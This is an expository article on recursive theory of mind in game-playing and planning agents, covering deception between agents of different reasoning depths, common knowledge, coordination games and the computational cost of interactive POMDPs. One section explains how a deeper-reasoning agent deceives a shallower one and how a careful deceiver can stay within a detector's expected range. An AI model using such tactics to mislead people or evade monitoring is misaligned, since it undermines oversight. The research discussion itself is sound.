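A simple rule also works well against the first-order opponent. Once a student starts winning, this opponent chooses one above the student's last number, so the student can keep winning by adding two to their own last number each time. All 16 students made that step more often than any other. Veltman and colleagues tested a fixed-step strategy, but it described the students poorly because, when they departed from the usual step, they still picked nearby numbers rather than random ones.

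In the negotiation study by de Weerd and colleagues, 27 students played eight games of Colored Trails with each of three agents, of orders 0, 1 and 2. The students knew they would face different agents, but not that the agents would reason to different depths. A third-order program classified each student's offers by the order they most resembled. The offers looked more second-order when students played the second-order agent, even though they played it only eight times.

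Pairs of students and second-order agents also came closest to deals in which neither side could gain without the other losing. Students scored higher than the zero-order agent, lower than the first-order agent and about the same as the second-order agent. The first-order agent therefore did better against people than in the simulations, where its concessions had mostly benefited zero-order partners.

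### Does evolution explain the limit?

De Weerd and colleagues designed their competitions partly to test the idea that theory of mind evolved because it helps individuals outwit each other. If gains shrink after the second order and deeper reasoning has drawbacks, natural selection might not have favored a third order. Shrinking gains alone wouldn't explain this, because selection can act on a small advantage that persists for enough generations, and the third-order players did have one. The simulations gave deeper reasoning no drawbacks, so they can't show that the drawbacks of a third order would outweigh its advantage.

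In *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) tested the evolutionary explanation more directly by simulating populations of agents with different orders of theory of mind, in which the more successful kinds became more common. In hide-and-seek, a purely competitive game, only agents of the highest order survived. In a coordination game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options, the population settled at two-thirds second-order and one-third first-order agents.

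In this model, competition continually favours deeper recursion, and the need to coordinate limits it. This fits the earlier result that a deeper partner is often no better when agents share a goal. The model also casts doubt on second-order theory of mind as a general limit in competition. Devaine and colleagues' agents learn about each other differently from de Weerd and colleagues' players, which protect themselves from deeper opponents by dropping an order of reasoning when it fails.

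Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, suggest that mistakes also help explain why reasoning stays limited. They studied the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot or let it continue. Limited reasoning evolved and flourished in their model under certain conditions, one of which was that individuals could make errors in their reasoning. Together, these models show that several different pressures could produce a limit, though none shows how human theory of mind actually evolved.

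### Exploiting an agent that reasons less deeply

An agent of a given order models only opponents that reason less deeply than it does. A deeper opponent can simulate the agent, predict how it will interpret each action, and choose one the agent will misread. The agent may even become more confident in its model as the deception proceeds, because the opponent's behaviour fits one of the simpler opponents it can model.

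Suppose a buyer values a lamp at either 100 or 40, and the seller can ask 80 or 30. A zero-order buyer shows how much she wants the lamp, and a first-order seller uses that to set the price. A second-order buyer who values the lamp at 100 knows that the seller is watching, so she acts indifferent and pays 30. The seller thinks 30 was the best price available and has no reason to suspect that she would have paid 80.

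A third-order seller expects this trick and may ask a buyer who seems indifferent for 80. If the buyer was pretending, the seller gets the full price. If she really values the lamp at 40, she leaves, and the seller loses a sale worth 30 while she loses a bargain worth 10. Asking for 80 pays only if more than 37.5% of the buyers who seem indifferent are pretending, because the expected revenue then exceeds the 30 the seller could have had for certain. When a smaller share is pretending, the third-order seller does worse than the first-order one.

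*Between Prudence and Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes simulations in which deeper reasoning led to successful deception, and to reasonable scepticism in response, when the agents' depths of reasoning were well matched. Agents that reasoned too deeply for their partners saw deception where there was none, and lost trust and rewards as a result.

Adding levels can't remove the vulnerability, since an opponent can always be one level deeper. In a zero-sum game, an agent can protect itself by choosing at random, but then it can't exploit the opponent. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a later paper by Alon and co-authors, proposes an alternative for agents that use interactive POMDPs. The agent checks whether the opponent's behaviour is consistent with any of its models of the opponent. If it isn't, the agent treats this as a sign of possible deception and switches to a defensive policy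 that makes exploitation less profitable, even if it doesn't understand the opponent's plan.

De Weerd and colleagues' second-order player does something similar, though less deliberately, when it stops relying on predictions that have failed. But an anomaly detector faces the same trade-off as the seller. If it is too sensitive, it will punish honest partners who behave unusually, and if it is not sensitive enough, a careful deceiver can avoid detection by staying within the range of behaviour the agent expects.

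## Cooperation when the levels of reasoning have no limit

Agents that want to cooperate face a different difficulty from agents trying to avoid exploitation. In one well-known result, the agents can never safely act together because no finite number of levels of reasoning is enough. Another well-known result shows, by contrast, that a few levels are enough to end cooperation that agents reasoning less deeply would have kept up.

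### Common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late but may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud in class, they all know that they all know, and so on at every further level.

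Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define the levels one at a time, for any fact *p*:

*E*<sup>1</sup>*p* = everyone knows *p*

*E*<sup>*k*+1</sup>*p* = everyone knows *E*<sup>*k*</sup>*p*

*Cp* = *E*<sup>1</sup>*p* and *E*<sup>2</sup>*p* and *E*<sup>3</sup>*p*, and so on

Some tasks need only a particular finite level. In the muddy children puzzle, *k* muddy children can work out that they are muddy if "at least one of us is muddy" is known to level *E*<sup>*k*</sup>. Looking at each other gets them only to *E*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. The adult's announcement supplies the missing level, even though every child already knows that at least one is muddy when two or more are.

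### The coordinated attack problem

No finite level of reasoning about each other's knowledge is enough for two generals to coordinate an attack on an enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him.

Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so B sends a confirmation. When that arrives, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that the confirmation got through. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, and whoever sent the last message is always unsure whether it arrived.

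Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages can solve the problem. Suppose that some plan works, and take the smallest number of deliveries after which the generals attack. It can't be zero, because then B would not know about the attack. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two always attack together, the other general must attack even if it did not arrive. The generals would therefore attack after one fewer delivery, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

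They also prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, the attack is common knowledge between them, and that unreliable messages can't create common knowledge. Generals who insist on certainty therefore never attack. *Common knowledge revisited* attributes the difficulty to the infinitely many new facts each general would have to learn.

Certainty is a strict requirement, though. If messengers get through 99% of the time, most commanders would accept the risk, and in the next problem they can.

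### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) replaced the demand for certainty with payoffs. In the version in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014), the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only General A learns which. A joint attack on a weak enemy earns each general 1 point. A general who attacks alone or attacks a strong enemy loses 2 points, and one who does not attack gets 0.

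If the enemy is weak, A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. Each general then sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

Let *x* be the chance that the other general stays put. Attacking a weak enemy has an expected payoff of (1 − *x*) − 2*x*, or 1 − 3*x*, so attacking is worthwhile only if *x* is below one-third.

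Now consider a general whose last message got no answer. Either the message went missing, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the reply went missing, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that the message itself went missing is therefore

ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = 1 / (2 − ε)

This is always more than one-half, because the message had to travel before the reply could fail. If ε is 1%, it is 50.25%.

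If A's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is strong and A stays put. If B's computer has sent nothing, B thinks the enemy is strong with probability 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%, and stays put too. If A's computer has sent one message, A knows that the enemy is weak but thinks it more likely than not that the message was lost, in which case B will stay put and A would attack alone. So A stays put. If B's computer has sent one message, B thinks it more likely than not that A's computer has sent only one, in which case A will stay put, so B does too. The same argument applies to A after two messages, to B after two, and so on.

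The generals therefore never attack, however many messages arrive. With ε at 1%, there is a 90% chance that the first ten messages all arrive, in which case both generals know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows, and so on for several levels. Another confirmation doesn't help, because it shows that the earlier messages arrived but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived too.

The confirmations prevent the attack. If A's computer sends a single message and B's computer never replies, A can attack whenever the enemy is weak, and B can attack whenever the message arrives. With ε at 1%, this earns A an average of 0.97 points against a weak enemy, and neither general could do better by changing plan. When B's computer is supposed to confirm, a missing confirmation makes A less confident that the message arrived, so A gives up an attack that would otherwise have been worth the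 risk.

The unravelling also requires the loss from attacking alone to exceed (1 − ε) times the gain from attacking together. If the loss were only half a point, A could safely attack after one unanswered message. When the condition holds, the exact numbers don't matter. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein’s Proof*, use a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, and the general who acts on an unanswered message expects to lose more than 1 point. *Faulty Communication* reports that the failure also occurs with more realistic message timing and in larger groups whose members never all meet at once.

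### Generals who reason to a limited depth

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would still refuse to attack after many messages. Strzalecki suggests they might attack because the argument against attacking after *n* messages depends on the same argument for every smaller number, and a general who can take only a few steps of reasoning never completes it.

Strzalecki starts from a level-0 general who always attacks. Under level-*k* reasoning, where each general assumes the other is exactly one level below, A attacks once A's computer has sent more than *k*/2 messages, and B attacks once B's has sent more than (*k* − 1)/2. At level 10, A needs six messages and B needs five. Coordination becomes likely as more messages are sent, but no number of messages is enough for generals of every level.

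In a cognitive hierarchy, where players expect a mixture of lower levels, there is such a number. With the working value of 1.5 steps per player and ε at 1%, an A at step 3 or above does not attack after one message, because most possible Bs would not attack if that message had been lost. But only 19% of players are at step 3 or above, so a B who has received one message faces at most about a 10% chance of attacking alone. Every B therefore attacks after one message, and every A after two.

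This works because of what the generals believe about each other. Even if all of them were deep reasoners, they would still attack if each thought the other was probably shallow. Strzalecki proves that the result holds even if some generals have no limit on their reasoning and know exactly how common such generals are, provided these unlimited reasoners make up less than a third of the population. They also attack after enough messages, because the other general will probably attack.

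Limited depth can preserve cooperation only if the level-0 general is already inclined to attack. With these payoffs, level 0 has to attack more than two-thirds of the time for Strzalecki's result to hold. If level 0 chooses at random instead, a level-1 general expects that it would be attacking alone half the time, so it doesn't attack, and neither does a general at any higher level.

Strzalecki cites an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people played a version of the game that capped the number of messages. In early rounds, few players held back, and everyone attacked after six or more messages. As they repeated the game, players wanted more messages before attacking, until they wanted more than the cap allowed and coordination collapsed. They may have learned to reason further, or learned that others did, but in either case limited depth helped them coordinate only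 while the game was new.

### High probability and public events

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet offered a different reply in 1989, replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*". A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with at least that probability, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on. There are still infinitely many levels, but they can all hold even when people are uncertain.

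When the single unconfirmed email arrives, B is certain that it has arrived and A gives that a probability of 99%, so its arrival is common 0.99-belief. This is well above the two-thirds confidence that an attack requires. The chain of confirmations never produces common *p*-belief for any *p* above one-half, because at every point one general thinks the last message probably failed. By this measure, ten confirmed emails are further from common knowledge than one email without a reply. Strzalecki objects that such measures place "almost common knowledge" far from common knowledge only because behaviour differs between them. He prefers to keep the intuitive measure and change the assumptions about how people reason.

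A public event lets people reach every level of knowledge about what others know without working through the levels one by one. Halpern and Moses note that it would not help if the adult told each muddy child privately that at least one of them was muddy, because no child would learn what the others had heard. An announcement to the assembled group works because everyone can see that everyone else is there and listening, and every level follows from that fact. Membership of a community can have the same effect, as it does for licensed drivers and the meaning of a red light.

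Halpern and Moses prove that computers on practical networks can't strictly attain common knowledge, because a machine can never be sure exactly when its messages arrive. They suggest that machines can still safely act as if a fact were common knowledge, provided they never encounter anything that contradicts this assumption. If Ann tells Bob face to face in their office that the key is in the drawer, they are close enough to common knowledge that neither needs a confirmation.

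### When a few levels end cooperation

In the problems so far, the agents wanted to act together but lacked enough shared knowledge. In the prisoner's dilemma below, shared knowledge itself prevents cooperation. Two players play three rounds, and in each round they both choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A "rational" player chooses whatever earns it the most points.

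Backward induction starts from the last round. Defecting in round 3 earns more whatever the other player does, and there is no later round for the other to retaliate in. In round 2, a player who knows the other will defect in round 3 sees that cooperating now won't change that, and so defects. For the same argument to apply in round 1, a player must also know that the other has reasoned this way about round 2. The table shows how many levels each step needs.

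| Round | Reason to defect | Levels of mutual knowledge of rationality | Levels of mutual knowledge of the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Defecting earns more whatever the other does | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | The other will defect in round 3 anyway | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | The other will defect in rounds 2 and 3 anyway | 2 | 3 |

Each extra round adds a level, so a hundred rounds would need 99 levels of mutual knowledge of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same count of levels in its example of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The farmer who would have to help first refuses because she knows her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour.

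The argument has a gap because it requires a player to consider what would happen in round 2 if both players had cooperated in round 1, which the argument itself rules out. If the other player does cooperate in round 1, that is evidence against what the player thought it knew, so expecting more cooperation may be reasonable.

Agents with fewer levels of reasoning stop partway through the argument. Suppose a simple agent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A zero-order agent best-responds to tit-for-tat, and each higher-order agent best-responds to the agent one order below it.

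| Agent | Moves with a partner who cooperates | Points against the agent one row up | Points with a partner of its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate | – | 9 |
| Zero-order | Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 11 | 7 |
| First-order | Cooperate, defect, defect | 9 | 5 |
| Second-order | Defect, defect, defect | 7 | 3 |

An agent gains 2 points against any partner in the table by reasoning one level further than that partner. If both players reason one level further, each loses 2 points. Adding a third order would change nothing because the second-order agent already defects in every round.

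As with the level-0 general, the cooperation comes from the simple agent's habit. If the simple agent moved at random, its partner could not influence it. A zero-order agent would therefore defect from the start, leaving no cooperation for deeper reasoning to eliminate.

### Reasoning about when to take the money

Players who reason by backward induction also stop at once in the Centipede Game, which Lenaerts and colleagues used to study how theory of mind might evolve. In their four-step version, the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles each time a player passes. Whoever takes the pot ends the game and gets 80% of it, leaving the rest to the other player. The first player gets 0.4 by taking immediately, while the player who takes at the fourth step gets 3.2 and leaves 0.8. People seldom take immediately. In most experiments, play ends between one-third and two-thirds of the way through.

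Each simulated strategy has two numbers, *t* and *k*. *t* is the earliest game step at which an agent would take if it did no reasoning, with 5 meaning never, and *k* is the number of reasoning steps. An agent with strategy (*t*, *k*) believes that its partner has strategy (*t*, *k* − 1), and at each reasoning step it plans to take one game step earlier if that earns more. Each reasoning step may also go wrong, which shifts the result one game step earlier or later. The population has 500 agents and 25 possible strategies, and agents tend to copy the strategies that earn more.

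The model fitted data from human players best with an error rate of 0.19 and fairly weak selection. With those settings, the most common number of reasoning steps was two, and strategies with more than three were the rarest, even though the model did not penalize reasoning. The group also describes a six-step game in a short paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Agents in that game could use up to six reasoning steps, but two was again the most common number and the average was close to two. In the numbering used here, *k* = 2 is first-order theory of mind.

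These results support only part of the pessimistic argument. Reasoning does make agents take earlier than their starting beliefs suggest, but those beliefs also evolved and became optimistic enough to offset much of this effect. Lenaerts and colleagues compared (1, 0), in which an agent takes at the first opportunity without reasoning, with (5, 3), in which an agent starts by believing that nobody will take and then reasons for three steps. The agent that reasons more deeply cooperates for longer and takes about halfway through.

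Which of the two strategies wins depends on the rate of reasoning errors. With an error rate of up to 0.06, selection always led to (1, 0). Between 0.06 and 0.12, either strategy could take over, depending on how common it was at the start, but (1, 0) had the advantage. Above 0.12, (5, 3) had the advantage. Errors in reasoning can therefore sustain cooperation that would end without them.

However, the finding depends on how the agents reason. Under two alternative reasoning rules, the best fit to the human data favoured zero or one reasoning step, and strong selection led back to (1, 0). In a version where the pot doesn't grow, agents that took early without reasoning dominated. The agents also can't learn whether a particular partner can be trusted, because their beliefs about partners are fixed.

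### Agents that look for reciprocity

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, simulated an agent that does try to find out. Their Bayesian Reciprocator cares about others to the extent that it believes they are like itself. Its utility is

*U<sub>i</sub>* = *R<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *B<sub>ij</sub>* *R<sub>j</sub>*

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is its own payoff, *R<sub>j</sub>* is the payoff of another agent *j*, and *B<sub>ij</sub>* is its belief that *j* has the same kind of utility function. Selfish agents count only their own payoff, and altruists count everyone's equally. Nobody can see another agent's type, so the Reciprocator infers it from behaviour.

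Suppose Ann and Bob take turns either keeping a point or giving it up so that the other gets 3. A Reciprocator gives if −1 + 3*B* is positive, so its belief *B* must be above one-third. It starts with a 50% probability that the other player is a Reciprocator, 25% that they are selfish and 25% that they are altruistic. If 5% of actions are mistakes, Bayes' rule changes Bob's beliefs about Ann as follows.

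| What has happened | Ann is a Reciprocator | Ann is selfish | Ann is an altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Ann gives | 65.5% | 1.7% | 32.8% |
| Ann keeps | 9.1% | 86.4% | 4.5% |
| Bob keeps by mistake, then Ann keeps | 65.5% | 32.8% | 1.7% |

The last two rows show what second-order theory of mind adds. Ann acts the same way in both, but in the last row Bob considers what she must now think of him. After his mistake, she puts the probability that he is a Reciprocator at only 9.1%, so a Reciprocator in her position would keep. Bob therefore doesn't take her refusal as a sign of selfishness, and he gives on his next turn. Her estimate then returns to 50%, and she gives too. Without second-order theory of mind, Bob would have concluded that Ann was selfish, and one mistake could have ended their cooperation.

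Bob's inference depends on Ann's beliefs about him, which depend on his beliefs about her, and so on. A program that stored each level separately would need exponentially more models as the levels increased, and in general it couldn't compute the infinite series. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that any event two agents witness together is common knowledge between them. Bob's model of Ann's beliefs is then what an outsider would conclude from everything that both of them have seen. Ann's model of Bob's beliefs uses the same shared observations, so one set of beliefs replaces the series.

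This keeps the number of belief sets low when events are either fully public or private to the pair involved, because the number then grows linearly with the number of agents. When different groups see different events, the agent needs a set for each group that has seen something together. In the worst case, that is 2<sup>*N*</sup> sets for *N* agents, or about a thousand for ten agents and a billion for thirty.

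Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in randomly generated games with different numbers of players, choices and payoffs. In populations of ten, where 2.5% of actions were mistakes, Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. Selfish agents won when pairs met less often. In games of nine rounds, Reciprocators outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes.

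They also entered the Reciprocator in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against well-known fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and unconditional defection. The Reciprocator was the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested, except when games were very short, errors were frequent or cooperation brought little benefit. The cooperative fixed strategies broke down when more than 10% of actions were mistakes, while the Reciprocator withstood two to three times that error rate.

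These results don't refute backward induction, because the Reciprocator values outcomes differently from the players that argument assumes. In the three-round dilemma, a Reciprocator that is certain its partner is also a Reciprocator values mutual cooperation at 3 + 3 = 6, compared with 5 for defecting against a cooperator. It therefore cooperates even in the last round, so the argument for defecting, which starts from defection in that round, doesn't apply. The Reciprocator also considers only the current round when it chooses, rather than planning several rounds ahead.

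The results also don't show how much of the Reciprocator's success comes from the second level of reasoning. Its rivals had different values or followed fixed rules, so the comparisons don't separate the effect of its concern for others from that of its ability to model their beliefs. They do show that agents that reason deeply can still cooperate when they care about each other's payoffs and can tell which other agents do too.

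The agents still depend on having seen the same things. When they met only once and had to judge each other by watching, Reciprocators could sustain cooperation even with more than 20% of actions going wrong, because everyone saw the same mistakes. But selfish agents took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong, because each agent still assumed that the others had seen what it saw, and their beliefs drifted apart without anyone noticing.

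## The cost of depth when agents plan under uncertainty

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues kept their Reciprocators' beliefs manageable by assuming that agents learn the same things from events they witness together. This assumption fails when agents gather evidence privately. Each agent then has to consider what the others may have seen, what they concluded from it and, at deeper levels, what they think everyone else concluded. The interactive POMDP, the standard framework for planning in this situation, shows why each added level requires more computation.

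### Building beliefs level by level

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, start with the level-0 agent, which solves an ordinary POMDP and so assigns probabilities only to states of the world. A level-1 agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a world state and a level-0 model of the other agent. A level-2 agent does the same with level-1 models, and so on. If *S* is the set of world states and *M*<sub>*j*,*l*−1</sub> is the set of models of agent *j* available to agent *i* at level *l*, then *i* has beliefs about the set

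*IS*<sub>*i*,*l*</sub> = *S* × *M*<sub>*j*,*l*−1</sub>, starting from *IS*<sub>*i*,0</sub> = *S*

A model of *j* contains everything needed to work out what *j* will do, including its current belief, its possible actions, what it can observe and what it wants. The framework also allows cruder models, such as one in which *j* acts at random. No agent can see another's model or change it directly. Ann can influence what Bob believes only by changing something he can observe.

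### One belief update in the tiger game

The standard example is a game with two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that makes the player lose 100. On each turn, the player either opens a door or gives up 1 point to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If *p* is the probability that a door is safe, opening it is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) points on average. On the last turn, this beats listening only if *p* is above 0.9. One growl raises *p* for the opposite door from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second from the same side raises it to 0.97, so the player needs to hear at least two before opening a door.

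In the two-player version, Ann and Bob play at the same time, each for their own points. If either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next turn, and earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each player also hears whether the other's door creaked, with 90% accuracy. Bob's choice never affects Ann's points directly, but she needs to know whether he opened a door, because that determines whether her old evidence still counts.

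Suppose both start with even odds and Ann knows this about Bob. She listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. To update her level-1 belief, she first solves Bob's POMDP to predict his action, which at even odds is to listen. She then considers what he might have heard. A growl from the left would have raised his probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a growl from the right would have lowered it to 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, Bob hears a growl from the left with probability 0.85, so the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.

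Last, she weights each combination by how probable it makes what she herself heard. A left growl and silence have a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. Multiplying by these numbers and rescaling gives the last column of the table.

| Tiger | Bob's probability for "left" | After imagining what Bob heard | After using what Ann heard |
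|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Ann now gives "left" a probability of 0.85. She also thinks there is a 74.5% chance that Bob leans the same way, although she doesn't know what he heard. At level 2, the belief she attributes to Bob would include a belief about her, so she would have to repeat the whole update from his side for each growl he might have heard.

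Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared a level-1 player with one that treats the other player as noise, with a fixed 80% chance of listening and a 10% chance of opening each door. With one turn left, the two do equally well, because there is no later turn for the other player's action to affect. With two or three turns left, reasoning at level 1 changes what the agent should do in this game and gives it a higher expected score. In one three-turn example, the level-1 player could predict after the first turn a 96.6% chance that the other player would listen, so it had more reason to trust the growls it had already heard. They did not work out the game at level 2.

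### Why the cost multiplies

Suppose an agent considers *M* candidate models at each level. Each model contains *M* models from the level below, so planning at level *l* requires solving on the order of *M*<sup>*l*</sup> POMDPs. If *M* is 10, the agent must solve about 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3.

Each of these POMDPs is already hard to solve. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) restates the result that exact planning in ordinary POMDPs is PSPACE-hard over a fixed number of steps and undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that the same holds for interactive POMDPs with a finite number of levels. An agent with no theory of mind faces this difficulty too, but deeper nesting rapidly increases the number of hard problems to solve.

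Undecidability rules out an exact solution, but an agent that discounts future rewards can get arbitrarily close to one by planning far enough ahead. If rewards are at most 100 points and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, then by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's formula 66 steps are enough to come within 1 point of the best value. However, the number of situations to plan for grows with every step. In the two-player tiger game, a player has three actions and six possible observations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) points out that there can be 18 different beliefs after one step, 324 after two and more than 100,000 after four. Computation grows exponentially with both recursion depth and planning distance, so a designer often has to reduce one to increase the other.

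No program can compute the exact beliefs or the best plan when there are infinitely many levels. To be optimal against every possible opponent, Ann would have to model Bob modelling her, including the very model she is using of him. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to the halting problem, which no general algorithm can solve. Every working agent therefore has to stop at some level.

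Adding agents multiplies the work again. In a group of *n*, Ann can think about any of *n* − 1 others, each of whom can think about *n* − 1 others, including Ann. At depth *k* this gives up to (*n* − 1)<sup>*k*</sup> chains of perspectives. For five agents, that is 4 chains at depth 1, 16 at depth 2 and 64 at depth 3. If Ann also keeps ten sampled models of each agent at every step of a chain, the numbers become 40, 1,600 and 64,000.

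An agent need not follow every chain of modelled agents to the same depth. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) defines a tree of modelled agents in which both the modeller's own capacity and the capacity it attributes to the agent being modelled limit the depth of each branch. The tree also stops growing when another level would improve the result by less than a fixed threshold. This stopping rule saves computation only if estimating the improvement takes less computation than adding the level.

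### Why the second level is harder to write down

The count of *M*<sup>*l*</sup> depends on a finite list of candidate models drawn up in advance. From the second level on, no finite list or formula can cover all the possibilities.

In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Ann's level-1 belief covers every probability Bob might assign, so it is generally a pair of curves, one for each position of the tiger. Each curve shows how likely Ann thinks each of Bob's possible beliefs is. A program can store an approximation of a curve fairly easily.

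A level-2 belief assigns probabilities to Bob's possible curves. A curve can have any shape, and describing it may take three numbers or three million, so a general level-2 belief can't be written as a function of a fixed set of variables. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that any computable belief nested to two or more levels leaves some lower-level beliefs without a probability.

The designer therefore has to restrict the beliefs the agent can consider. In their level-2 tests, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz assumed that the other player held one of two level-1 beliefs, each equally likely. This makes the computation possible, but the agent can't recognise a belief the designer left out.

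Another option is to start from a few known beliefs and list only those that agents could reach from them. The list stays finite but grows quickly. Hoang and Low (2013) report in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* that, in a small game with 10 states, 3 actions and 8 observations, such a method had to track 66,110 combinations of world state and opponent's belief to plan two steps ahead, and 1,587,010 to plan three. Each step multiplied the number by about 24, the number of actions times the number of observations.

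### When everyone can see the state of the world

Deeper recursion takes much less computation when agents can fully observe the state. Hoang and Low's nested MDP is a planning method for this case. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a POMDP in which the agent always sees the current state. At level 0, an agent works out its best action in every state by assuming that the other agent acts at random. At each higher level, it assumes that the other agent uses some mixture of the levels below, as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

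The result at each level is a table with an action for every state. Since both agents see the state, Bob's level-1 table is the same whether Ann consults it directly or as part of a longer chain of reasoning. She can compute it once and reuse it. Level *k* then requires 2*k* tables across both agents. If Ann recomputed every table each time she needed it, she would compute 2<sup>*k*</sup>. At level 10, reuse reduces the number of tables from 1,024 to 20.

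The total number of operations is *O*(*kh*|*S*|<sup>2</sup>), meaning it grows no faster than this product, where *k* is the number of levels, *h* is the number of steps planned ahead and |*S*| is the number of states. With 1,000 states and 10 steps, one level takes roughly 10 million basic operations and ten levels take roughly 100 million. Under partial observation, however, Bob's action depends on what he has seen, so Ann needs a prediction for every belief he might hold.

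Hoang and Low tested the method on a simulated crossroads with more than 18,000 states, where an autonomous car had to get past a simulated human driver. Over 800 runs, cars at levels 1 and 2 did better than a car at level 0 on a combined measure of delays and accidents. The assumption of full observation is reasonable at a clear crossroads, where drivers can see one another.

### What full observation leaves out

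An agent that assumes everyone sees everything can't represent a false belief. In the office story, Bob would assume that Ann saw him at the window and knows that he knows about the drawer, so he would have no reason to message her. The nested MDP can nest predictions with little computation because it leaves out the nested beliefs that made second-order theory of mind useful there.

If Ann made this mistake in the tiger game, she would assume that Bob could see the tiger and would open the safe door every turn. She would therefore expect the tiger to move every turn, so she could never combine the evidence from two growls. One growl makes her only 85% sure where the tiger is, which is not enough to open a door, so she would keep listening and lose a point each time. Hearing no creak from Bob's door wouldn't correct her, because she would be certain that she had misheard.

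Hoang and Low also built a compromise called I-POMDP Lite, in which the agent has a partial view but assumes that the other agent has a full view. They compared it with an approximate interactive POMDP player in a zero-sum game. Both players reasoned at level 1 and faced level-0 opponents, one with a partial view and one with a full view. Scores are averages over 1,000 contests.

| Player | Steps planned ahead | Score against partial view | Score against full view | Planning time (seconds) |
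|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive POMDP | 2 | 13.3 | −37.9 | 177 |
| Interactive POMDP | 3 | Out of memory | Out of memory | – |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.02 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 3 | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.45 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.4 | 24.7 | 24.4 |

I-POMDP Lite, which needs less computation, scored higher than the interactive POMDP player even against the opponent with a partial view, though only the interactive POMDP player modelled that opponent correctly. Hoang and Low attribute this mainly to I-POMDP Lite's ability to plan further ahead. That can't be the whole explanation, because I-POMDP Lite scored at least as well when it planned only one step ahead. In a version with more informative observations, it scored 11.2 with one step, compared with 5.7 for the interactive POMDP player with two. Approximations in the interactive POMDP player probably also lowered its score.

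The scores against the opponent with a full view suggest that overestimating what an opponent can see is safer than underestimating it. This makes sense in a zero-sum game, where an agent that expects a well-informed opponent leaves it less to exploit. It may not hold when agents cooperate, because an agent that overestimates what its partner knows will fail to pass on information.

Hoang and Low prove that the loss from a wrong prediction grows at most in proportion to the size of the error. With their game's settings, however, the bound on that loss is about 55,000 times the prediction error times the largest payoff, while the total score over an endless game can't exceed 20 times the largest payoff. The bound is therefore informative only if the predicted probabilities are off by less than about a tenth of a percentage point, so the experiments are better evidence for the method.

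Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, also keep the number of MDPs proportional to depth, but let the agent learn how deeply others reason. The agent starts with an estimate of their average level and revises it after each round. It solves the MDPs only once if it assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below it, but if it assumes a mixture of lower levels, it has to solve them again whenever the estimate changes. The paper contains no experiments.

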